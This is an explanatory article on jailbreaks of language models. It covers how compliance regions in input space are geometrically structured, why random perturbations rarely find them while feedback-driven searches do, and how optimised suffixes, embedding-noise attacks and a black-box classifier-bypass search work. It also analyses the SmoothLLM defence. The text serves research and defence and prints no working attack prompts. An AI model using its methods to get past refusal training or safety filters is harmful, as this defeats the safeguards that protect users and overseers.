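# Jailbreaks in narrow regions of input space: how they are found and when random probes miss them

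## What is a jailbreak, and what makes one narrow?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose and work in many wordings. Others work only in one exact form, and a tester who makes small random changes to a refused request will seldom find them, though a search that learns from its attempts often does. This is partly because each input is a point in a very large space, and what a tester finds depends on how much of that space makes the model comply and where that part lies.

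Suppose a library runs a chatbot whose developer trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader types "Who is the murderer?" and the chatbot declines. In this example, a jailbreak is any version of the question that gets the chatbot to name the murderer.

### From a question to an answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Each token has an embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers that represents it at the model's input. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) write the whole prompt as a matrix with one column per token in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. If a prompt has five tokens and each embedding has 4,000 numbers, the prompt is a point in a space of 20,000 dimensions.

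The matrix then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors, called activations. Researchers often study the activation at the last token because it can carry information from the entire question. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. It draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

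Sampling temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the top-scoring token, while higher temperatures make lower-ranked tokens more likely. The same question can therefore get a refusal one time and the murderer's name the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four small open models from 2024 and 2025, using twenty combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once between refusal, partial answer and compliance. At temperature 1 alone, the figure was 13% to 24%. Even at temperature 0 it was 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent grading.

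Refusal training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, until the model is likely to refuse examples of requests the developer wants it to turn down. The library's developer would supply many questions about endings, each paired with a polite refusal. This doesn't give the model an explicit rule, so its behaviour on an oddly worded question depends on how the training generalises.

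### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. The number of tries matters a great deal. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case from the literature with 392 tries per request: a prompt that succeeds one time in a hundred then counts as broken with probability 98%. They also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model and by now history, at a high temperature. No jailbreak was involved, and the ASR was still 83%. (Many of those requests were barely harmful, as they note themselves.)

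A judge, sometimes a person but usually another model, also has to decide which answers count as harmful. Models are poor judges of contested answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 and above as harmful. Measured against these labels, automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This finding applies only to hard cases, because the human raters saw only answers that one automated judge had already flagged. Judges also err in different directions. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave the same 596 answers to four judges. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones, while three small chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

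The formula for repeated tries also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a hundred as a success, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success over a hundred refused tries is about 63%.

### The compliance region

For a single request, such as the one for the murderer's name, the compliance region is the set of inputs that carry the request and to which the model complies. Because the model's answers to the same input vary, the definition needs a cut-off for how often the model must comply. *Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026) defines an input's compliance probability as the share of its sampled answers that comply, then divides the input space into stable refusal, stable compliance and an unstable band between them. As evidence for the band, it reports that when harmful requests were reworded in steps, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate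 (ASR) rose from 2% to 4%, 11%, 56% and finally 77%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a pooled rate of 56% would also arise if 56% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did. Larsen's repeated runs of identical prompts are better evidence for the band, although most of those prompts never changed label.

Where to put the cut-off depends on how many tries an attacker has. An attacker with only one try needs an input that the model complies with most of the time. With a hundred tries, an input that works 1% of the time is already useful, so the cut-off is lower and the region is larger.

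The decision boundary is the surface that separates refusal from compliance, and its shape depends on the space used to represent inputs. Token strings are discrete. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a five-token question has about half a million neighbours that differ in one token and about a hundred billion that differ in two. Closeness in spelling is also a poor guide to closeness in meaning. "Who is the murdered?" is one letter away from the reader's question but asks for something else, so an answer to it would not count as a jailbreak. The US standards body NIST (2025) gives the opposite case, a forbidden word drawn as a picture with keyboard characters. As a string, the picture shares almost nothing with the plain word, but it has the same meaning.

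Inputs in embedding space are continuous, and a small change is a short distance, but real text occupies only scattered points. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, separate attacks that append real tokens from attacks that append arbitrary vectors, which can't be entered as text. A region where the model complies can be large in embedding space and still contain hardly any text.

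The scale of activation space differs from layer to layer. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) shifted the activations of refused requests in random directions inside Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model. The model's resistance to harmful requests fell as the shift grew, and it fell steeply within a particular range of distances. That range was farther from the original activations in deeper layers, so a shift that is large for an early layer may be negligible in a late one.

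### Three senses of "narrow"

People call a jailbreak narrow for different reasons, and it helps to give each its own name.

- **Rare:** few inputs comply under a stated sampling distribution. Without the distribution the claim has no content, because inputs drawn from all possible strings and inputs drawn from light rewordings of one question give different answers.
- **Fragile:** a given jailbreak loses compliance when the input changes slightly.
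- **Directional:** starting from a refused prompt, only a few directions lead to compliance within a given distance.

Suppose the input space is a flat sheet, the refused question is a dot on it, and the model complies with every input beyond a straight line drawn one centimetre to the right of the dot. The model complies on half the sheet, and an input well beyond the line still gets compliance after any small change. But a random step of 1.1 centimetres from the dot crosses the line in only about one direction in seven, and a step of 0.9 centimetres never does. Compliance is therefore rare only among points close to the dot, where finding it depends on the direction of the step as well as its length.

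Covering the sheet with a chessboard of one-millimetre squares, alternating between refusal and compliance, illustrates fragility on its own. Half the sheet complies again, and compliance lies a millimetre or so away in practically every direction. But moving several millimetres from a jailbreak lands on a refusal about half the time.

A compliance region can be rare without being far from the refused question or easy to leave by a small change. Suppose the sheet is as large as a football pitch, the compliance region is a disc the size of a small coin, and the refused question is just outside the disc's edge. A point drawn at random from the sheet lands in the disc about once in 23 million draws. But nearly half of all very short steps from the question lead into the disc, and a jailbreak at the disc's centre still works after any nudge shorter than the radius.

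A pocket is a small compliance region surrounded by inputs that the model refuses, and it can be narrow in all three ways. For example, a disc of one millimetre radius might lie three centimetres from the dot. Only about one direction in a hundred points at it, and a step in that direction must also stop at the right distance. A tester who takes a few dozen short random steps could easily miss both this pocket and the half-sheet beyond the line, and the two failures would look identical in the records. In thousands of dimensions, the half-sheet becomes far harder to hit by chance, for reasons given in the next section.

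Some evidence suggests that real models are directional. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues on 13 open chat models. Subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones gives a refusal direction. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. LeVi and colleagues found, in experiments that included Llama 2, that gradient-based attacks on different prompts move towards similar compliance directions. In most layers of Vicuna-7B, however, Gao and colleagues found no straight boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, and they describe refusal as a closed region that an activation can leave on any side. The two accounts may be compatible, because a closed region can have one near wall and several distant ones. Few directions would then lead out of the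 region within a short distance, but many would within a longer one.

### Probes and searches

A local random probe is a small random change to an input, made without using the model's earlier responses. A tester can start from a refused prompt and look for a jailbreak nearby, as when the librarian tries fifty slightly misspelt versions of the reader's question. This estimates what share of nearby prompts the model complies with. A tester can also start from a known jailbreak and check whether it survives small changes, which measures its fragility. Neither result predicts the other. With the straight line on the sheet, short probes from the dot find nothing, but a jailbreak far beyond the line survives every small change. On the chessboard, the first probe may well find a jailbreak, but about half of the small changes to that jailbreak make it fail.

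Dubey and colleagues use random changes in the first way, adding isotropic noise (noise that favours no direction) to the embeddings of a refused prompt and drawing it afresh for every try. Some of their runs were hardly local, since the noise ranged from 6% to 240% of the length of the prompt's own vector, depending on the model. They chose the amount of noise for each model after a trial on a few prompts, so the method used a little feedback. A family of defences relies on the second use. In randomized smoothing, as NIST describes it, a classifier outputs the label that comes up most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input, so an attack that small changes can break tends to fail.

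A search that keeps what worked can need far fewer tries than blind guessing, even when each of its steps is random. Blind guessing takes about 10,000 tries on average to open a lock with four dials of ten digits. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, forty tries are enough, because each correct digit can be kept while the others are found. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most strong attacks on language models as a loop of this kind, which proposes candidates, scores them, selects the better ones and updates the next round of proposals.

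*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) shows how similar random probing and search can be. Its Boundary Attack, which targeted image classifiers, starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong, however distorted, and takes random steps that also move slightly towards the original picture. It keeps a step only if the classifier is still wrong. After many steps, the remaining changes to the original were about as small as those made by gradient methods of the time. The attack uses the same Gaussian noise as a random probe, but it does better because it builds on the steps that succeeded.

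### What the tester can see

How much a tester can learn from a failed attempt depends on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues define white-box access as having the weights and internal states and being able to compute gradients. For each number in the input, a gradient gives how fast a chosen output would change if that number changed slightly, so the tester can learn from a single calculation which way to move in all 20,000 dimensions.

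Score access gives only the model's probabilities or logits. The model still refuses the librarian's question, but the tester can see that one misspelling raised the chance of a compliant opening from 0.1% to 0.3%, and can build on that misspelling. With yes-or-no access, the tester learns only whether the model complied. A refusal no longer shows whether a change helped, so the Boundary Attack has to begin from an input that already works.

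Access to a chatbot's text alone falls between those two. A judge with a five-point scale can roughly score how hesitant or flat a refusal is. But even one bit per query can be enough. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report an automated search that got past commercial safeguards using only whether a classifier had flagged each attempt. The search targeted a separate filter around the model, so it followed the filter's boundary rather than the boundary of the model's own refusals.

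Permission to read information from a model is separate from permission to change its internal values. The embedding noise method of Dubey and colleagues needs only the model's answers, not gradients or scores, but it also requires altering numbers inside the model's input layer. A user who can only type into a chat window cannot run it.

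## Why does random noise rarely cross a nearby boundary?

On a flat sheet, with the line one centimetre from the dot, a random step of 1.1 centimetres crosses the line in about one direction in seven. In a room, where the line becomes a wall one centimetre from the dot, the same step crosses the wall in one direction in 22. In ten dimensions it crosses in about one direction in 19,000. The wall is still one centimetre away and the model still complies with inputs in half of the space, but a much larger share of directions run nearly parallel to the wall.

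### A flat boundary in many dimensions

Let r be the distance from a refused input to a flat decision boundary, and let D be the number of dimensions. A tester adds isotropic Gaussian noise by adding an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The squared length of the noise is the sum of D squares that average σ² each, so the noise has a typical length R of σ√D. When D is large, this length hardly varies from draw to draw.

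Isotropic noise looks the same however one turns the axes, so turn them until one axis points straight at the boundary. Only the noise along that axis matters, because movement along the others leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. The noise on that axis is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ = R/√D, and the input crosses if this number exceeds r. The probability of crossing is therefore

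Φ(−r/σ) = Φ(−r√D/R),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For example, a prompt of 20 tokens whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each has D = 81,920 dimensions. √D is about 286, so random noise of length R typically moves the prompt only about R/286 towards the boundary or away from it.

| Length of the noise | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| r | below 10^−17,000 |
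| 10r | about 10^−180 |
| 50r | about 1 in 190 million |
| 100r | about 0.2% |
| 286r | about 16% |
| 1,000r | about 39% |

The chance that random noise crosses the boundary approaches 50% for very long noise but never exceeds it, because half of all draws move away from the boundary. The chance rises abruptly with the length of the noise. At length 100r, about 330 independent tries give an even chance of at least one crossing, but at length 50r it takes more than 100 million tries.

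Whether noise of length 100r is drastic depends on how r compares with the length of the input vector. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) offers a theoretical benchmark from convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. It proves that such networks with random weights have adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that change the network's output) at a distance of roughly the input's length divided by √D. The proof assumes a fixed depth and a limit on how fast the layers widen. If a refused prompt were that close to a flat boundary, a push in the right direction would need only 1/286 of the length of the prompt's vector to cross, while random noise as long as the vector would cross 16% of the time. Noise that large can ruin the input. As Dubey and colleagues raised the noise on embeddings, many answers turned into nonsense,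 switched language or looped.

### How much bending the result tolerates

Real decision boundaries are not perfectly flat. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how far the result for flat boundaries extends. They measure the distance from the input to the first label change along a line in a random direction. For a flat boundary, this distance is about √D times r, with high probability and within constant factors that do not depend on D. The factors are loose because the distance varies a good deal from line to line. In the prompt example, half of all random lines meet the boundary within 424r, and one in twenty meets it within 146r.

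To measure how much the boundary bends, take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it. Let q be the smallest radius of these balls over all points on the boundary. The curvature κ is 1/q, which is zero for a flat boundary. The theorem extends the √D rule to a smooth curved boundary if κr is no more than about 0.2/D, though a further constant makes the condition somewhat stricter. For the 20-token prompt, q has to be at least 410,000 times r.

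The condition is this strict because a random step runs almost parallel to the boundary. For every r it moves towards the boundary, it typically moves about 286r along it. Over that distance, a surface with radius q departs from its tangent plane by about (286r)²/2q. This is a tenth of r when q is 410,000r, but it would be as large as r if q were ten times smaller. Noise would then reach a boundary that curves around the input much sooner than the formula predicts, and it could completely miss one that curves away.

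Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, replaced this condition with one that doesn't require a smooth surface. The boundary near the input must stay between two parallel planes, except in places the noise seldom reaches. They also covered noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose the noise acts on only 819 of the 81,920 dimensions. If those dimensions include the direction that leads straight to the boundary, the factor falls from 286 to √819, or about 29. If they are all at right angles to that direction, the noise never crosses the boundary.

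### Searching one per cent of the dimensions

The theorem of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also covers what they call semi-random noise, in which an attacker searches a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace for the shortest step that changes the label. That step is about r√(D/m) long.

The Pythagorean theorem also explains this result. If an arrow of length 1 points straight at the boundary, its projection onto a random m-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of m/D, so the projection is about √(m/D) long. The best step within the subspace follows this projection and must be about r√(D/m) long to reach the boundary. With a random 1% of the dimensions, m is 819 and the step is about 10r long, compared with roughly 90r for ten dimensions and 286r for a random line.

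The shorter crossing distance comes from the search, not from the smaller space. Gaussian noise confined to the same random 819 dimensions, with no search, must still be about 286r long to cross the boundary 16% of the time. An attacker who can work with only a small part of the input can therefore get most of the benefit of a full search, if they can tell which steps help.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four older image networks, with 1,000 images for each. They searched random subspaces, containing between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, for the shortest step that changed the label. The average length was within 10% of the prediction in every case. These averages test searches within a subspace, not pure noise, which corresponds to m = 1. Curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they inferred that it was small from the good fit and from two-dimensional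 slices through the boundary.

### Pockets or a broad region

When random noise fails but a search succeeds, the cause could be a flat boundary like the one above or a pocket. Researchers studying image classifiers debated these two explanations long before anyone attacked chatbots.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to look for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. For one small network that read handwritten digits, changes of about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every image. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of images. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They compared these to the rational numbers, because there are fractions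 arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but a number drawn at random is practically never one of them.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept that such a classifier is possible in principle, since one could define a rule that mislabels every fraction and labels everything else correctly. But they ask why training would produce such a strange rule, and the analogy offers no mechanism.

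Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that does not depend on adversarial inputs lying in small pockets. Suppose a network's output is close to a weighted sum of its 81,920 inputs, and that all the weights are the same size. Raising each input slightly if its weight is positive, and lowering it by the same amount if its weight is negative, makes all 81,920 contributions push the output the same way. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel, and their sum is typically about 286 times the size of a single one. The aligned change is therefore about √D times as effective as a random change of the same length, where D is the number of inputs.

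"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a digit-reading network that misread 89.4% of images after a single step changed each pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. As the length of the step varied, the errors occurred over continuous ranges of length. Training the network on images with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel hardly helped, since it still misread 86.2% of the attacked images. Training on attacked images reduced this to 17.9%. Random noise seldom contains much of the harmful direction, so a network that trains on it learns little about resisting that direction.

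Attacks also transfer between networks, which is further evidence against pockets. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fool another trained on different data. Two networks that learn the same task could easily end up with similar weights, but they would be unlikely to develop tiny pockets in the same places. When Goodfellow and colleagues compared their network with a simple linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong.

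If a pocket of "frog" images sat inside the "dog" region, cut off from all other frogs, the frog region would be in separate pieces. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) looked for such gaps in an image network. It tested 1,000 pairs, each made up of an ordinary image and an adversarial image with the same label, and found a continuous path between every pair that never left the region. The follow-up, *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026), studies whether a surface inside the region can fill closed loops. That is less useful for finding pockets, because in three or more dimensions a loop can slide around a ball-shaped gap.

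The 2017 paper also found that the boundary near ordinary images is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that different images share many of the curved directions. In a network for small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, 200 shared directions accounted for 64% of the length of an average adversarial change. For random noise the figure was 25%, as expected from √(200/3,072).

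Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how extensive the class regions are. They started from random noise images and followed the gradient until a network was at least 90% confident of a chosen class. For small colour images, the results varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along about 20. They conclude that each class region fills nearly all of image space, which would put every image close to every class. The experiment shows that a region is within reach from almost anywhere, but not that it fills the space, because a huge number of tiny scattered pockets could produce the same spread of samples.

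*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ruling out isolated pockets. For each of 100 test images, they found up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was especially close, then measured the distance to it along random mixtures of those directions. If the close regions were isolated pockets, most mixtures should miss them. Instead, the boundary usually stayed close, and the distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. In a minority of cases, though, the boundary was much farther away between the chosen directions. They could also use only the mixtures that remained valid images, sometimes as few as 40% for an ordinarily trained network.

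For image networks, the evidence favours broad regions that are close in some directions and far away in most. The evidence is less clear for language models. The work on Vicuna-7B described earlier found no straight boundary between harmful and harmless prompts in most layers, so the formula for flat boundaries may not hold for language models.

### Large noise and small attacks

If the boundary is flat, the crossing formula also gives the distance to it from the size of the noise and the rate of errors it causes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with small colour images. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54. If it causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image.

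In tests on several now-outdated image classifiers, this prediction was close to the distance of the nearest error that a gradient search could find for most images. For one photograph of a panda, noise of length 31.4 produced the label "miniature poodle" once in a thousand draws. From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. However, a search for any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, so a distance estimated from the noise rate for one kind of error can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

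They conclude that failures under heavy noise and nearby adversarial examples come from the same error set. The noise test measures how much of a wide cloud around the input lies in that set, and the adversarial search measures how close the set comes to the input. For jailbreaks, the error set is the compliance region. If heavy noise sometimes makes the model comply, that is a reason to expect that a much smaller change can too.

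Part of the argument holds for regions of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets that the noise hits with a given probability, a half-space is farthest from a typical noisy point. Suppose noise of length R on the 20-token prompt makes the model comply 1% of the time. Then at least half of the noisy prompts are within R/123 of a point where the model complies, even if the compliance region consists entirely of pockets. The original prompt might be farther away, because the guarantee covers only the noisy prompts.

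A model that rarely fails under noise can still have an error close to an input, because noise practically never lands in a tiny pocket, even one right beside the input. Resistance to small attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to noise either. Ford and colleagues examined a digit classifier whose training had made it resistant to small changes. It was right 78.2% of the time under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary digit classifier. The resistant network had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either ink or blank, which makes it far from linear.

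None of this explains why r is small. Several theorems derive nearby errors from high dimension alone, but they assume each class spreads fairly evenly over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested that assumption by shrinking the same images to several resolutions. The share of the space each class occupied fell exponentially as the dimension rose, which can leave those theorems with no useful bound. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

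### From continuous noise to text

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often unreadable, that an attacker adds to a request and optimises to make the model comply. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes. Even if 10^60 of them worked, someone guessing at random would need about 10^30 tries. But each suffix has only about 640,000 neighbours (20 × 31,999) that differ from it in one token, so an attacker with enough computing power could try them all.

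The effects of the tokens in a random suffix largely cancel, much as the components of random noise do. In a simple model, each token adds a fixed amount to a compliance score, whatever the other tokens are, and these amounts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total for a random 20-token suffix is then typically 4 or 5 away from zero. The best token for a position adds about 4.1, so the best suffix scores about 83. Trying all 640,000 one-token changes and keeping the best token at each position would find it. A random suffix would reach even half that score only about once in 10^20 draws.

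In a real model, a token's effect depends on the tokens around it, so one pass over the neighbours is rarely enough and attackers repeat the process. Gradients can shorten the list of candidates, as a later section explains.

The theorem about √D does not cover these token changes. It applies to an input that can move any distance in any direction, whereas text can only jump from one token to another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured these jumps in BERT-tiny, a small, older language model. The closest two of its 30,522 tokens differed by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differed most, which is 30 times the smallest perturbation the paper studies. The gap between a typical token and its nearest neighbour was more than three times the gap between that closest pair.

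Rounding a slightly changed embedding to the nearest token can undo the change completely. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which perturbed embeddings differed measurably from the originals, but the nearest token was the original one every time. Rounding can also make larger changes fail. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an embedding optimised to stop a model from finishing its reasoning. Replacing it with the nearest real tokens moved it so far that the attack consistently failed.

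A nearby boundary in embedding space therefore doesn't guarantee a jailbreak that someone could type. Typed jailbreaks can also exist when the boundary is far away, because swapping one token can move the prompt across a wide region where the model refuses. The directions of these jumps depend on the vocabulary, and the directions of random rewordings depend on the rules that generate them, so isotropic noise is a poor model for both. As with the noise that acts on only 819 dimensions, the chance of crossing could be much higher or much lower than the formula gives, depending on how the available directions line up with the boundary.

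Text attacks also test a finite list of candidates. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) contrasts an idealised attacker, who can choose any point in a continuous region around a text, with a practical one, who checks a fixed number of paraphrases. It connects the two only through a linear approximation close to the original text. It also stresses that one successful paraphrase proves that a jailbreak exists, but failure of the whole list doesn't rule one out, because there may be a jailbreak among the paraphrases that the attacker never generated.

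## Which jailbreaks stop working when a few characters change?

Suppose a reader has found a prompt that gets the library's chatbot to name the murderer, and a librarian copies it with a few typos. If the prompt asks the chatbot to play the detective and give the closing speech, the copy will probably still work, because the prompt works through its meaning and a few typos don't change that. But if the prompt is the plain question followed by gibberish from a computer search, the copy will probably fail, because the gibberish works only through its exact tokens.

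This difference separates the known families of jailbreak fairly well, with some exceptions. Researchers have measured fragility mainly for optimised suffixes and for role-play and persuasion jailbreaks. For several other families, we can only infer it from how the jailbreaks work.

### Optimised suffixes

The clearest results concern adversarial suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 search method that uses gradients to choose each token. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took GCG suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2 and changed some of their characters at random. Intact, the suffixes had an ASR of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Changing as little as 5% of the characters usually cut the ASR by at least half. Changing 10%, or roughly ten characters in a typical suffix, brought it below 1% for some types of edit. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree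 about which types.)

Changing one character can stop a gibberish suffix from working because the tokenizer may split the surrounding text differently, replacing one token with two or three others. In ordinary prose, the model can usually still recognise a misspelled word because its training text contained many misspellings. But a gibberish suffix has no intended word to recognise. The search chose its tokens only for their effect on the model's answer, and the replacement tokens have a different effect.

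A suffix that is fragile in this way may still work on other requests, so mistyping part of it can harm an attack more than replacing the whole request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that most of 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimised for a single request on Gemma2-2B, a 2024 model, also worked on others. A suffix needed to break only 2% of the requests tested to count as working on other requests.

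### A defence built on fragility

Robey and colleagues built a defence on this result, which they also call SmoothLLM. It needs only the ability to send prompts to the model, and it works as follows:

1. It makes N copies of the incoming prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. It changes a share q of the characters in each copy. A swap edit replaces characters at scattered positions, an insert edit adds new characters at scattered positions, and a patch edit replaces one unbroken run.
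3. It collects the model's answer to each copy, and a judge labels each answer as compliance or refusal.
4. If more than half of the answers comply, the user receives one of those. Otherwise the user receives one of the refusals.

The edits can land anywhere in the prompt, since the position of a suffix, if there is one, is unknown.

Robey and colleagues estimate how often the vote ends in refusal by assuming a sharp threshold. A suffix is k-unstable if changing at least k of its characters always makes the jailbreak fail and changing fewer never does. The chance that an edited copy gets a refusal is then the chance that at least k of the suffix's characters change.

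Their prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the suffix. At q = 10%, each copy gets 16 swaps. Picking 16 of the 168 positions at random is like dealing 16 cards from a pack of 168 in which 95 are red. The chance that exactly i swaps land in the suffix is

P(i) = C(95, i) × C(73, 16 − i) / C(168, 16),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, give the general form of this formula. (The version in the *SmoothLLM* preprint contains a misprint.) About nine swaps land in the suffix on average. Adding up P(i) from k to 16 gives the chance of a refusal for one copy. With ten copies the vote ends in refusal if at least five refuse, because a tie counts as a refusal.

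| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | One copy gets a refusal | Vote of ten ends in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.2% | practically always |
| 8 | 79% | 99% |
| 10 | 41% | 39% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

These figures leave out the one swap in a hundred that puts back the same character. Including those swaps would lower some of the figures by a few points.

Voting exaggerates a defence's existing strength or weakness, making it nearly perfect or nearly useless. The amount of editing matters just as much. At q = 5% each copy gets only eight swaps, so a suffix with k = 8 breaks only if all eight land in it. The chance of breaking it is below 1%, compared with 79% at q = 10%.

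The original results are dated, since they come from 2023 models. With swap edits and more than six copies, GCG's attack success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies at q = 10% cut it from 98% to between 14% and 40% on Vicuna, depending on the type of edit. Robey and colleagues also optimised suffixes against a differentiable stand-in for the defended model, and these did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

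The defence also made answers to ordinary prompts less accurate, because it edits those prompts too. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. When prompts were heavily edited, models sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges wrongly count such a reply as a successful jailbreak.

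Newer tests are less favourable to SmoothLLM. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found that it reduced the ASR of GCG from 95.2% to 8.6% on Vicuna and from 49.4% to 0.8% on Llama 2. On Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, the ASR fell only from 19.4% to 12.0%. They do not explain the difference. Perhaps the few suffixes that worked on Qwen2.5 belonged to requests the model barely refused, so even a damaged suffix was enough. SmoothLLM also reduced the share of instructions Qwen2.5 followed correctly from 61.6% to 31.3%, a larger loss than in earlier tests.

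### A gradual decline instead of a threshold

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption of a sharp threshold on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Starting from 500 harmful requests, they generated jailbreaks and changed more and more characters. The ASR did not drop to zero at some value of k. It fell quickly at first and then levelled off slightly above zero. For swaps in GCG suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

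ASR(i) ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013,

where i is the number of changed characters.

A curve of this shape results if each changed character has an independent chance p of ruining the suffix, which then survives i changes with probability (1 − p)^i. The fitted rate of 0.376 corresponds to a p of about 31%, and the fitted rate of 0.112 for patch edits corresponds to about 11%. Patch edits may do less damage per character because ten neighbouring characters may belong to only three or four tokens, while ten scattered ones can damage up to ten.

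Their certificate is a proven lower limit on how often the defence works if its assumptions hold. It replaces k-instability with a looser condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters change. Setting ε to zero gives k-instability. A single copy then gets a refusal with probability at least (1 − ε) times the chance that k or more edits land in the suffix.

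In their worked case, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and each copy gets 24 swaps. They accept an ε of 5%, which the fitted curve reaches at k = 6. At least six swaps land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so the limit for one copy is 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. For a vote of ten copies, the formula gives more than 99.99%.

That last figure is too optimistic if some suffixes are more fragile than others. The formula requires ε for a single suffix, but the measured curve averages over many. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any amount of editing and the rest always break. The average is still 5%, but every copy of a surviving suffix succeeds, so the vote would stop about 95% of attacks no matter how many copies it used. To find out which case applies, one would have to edit each suffix many times and report the results for each separately.

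### Tokens a suffix can do without

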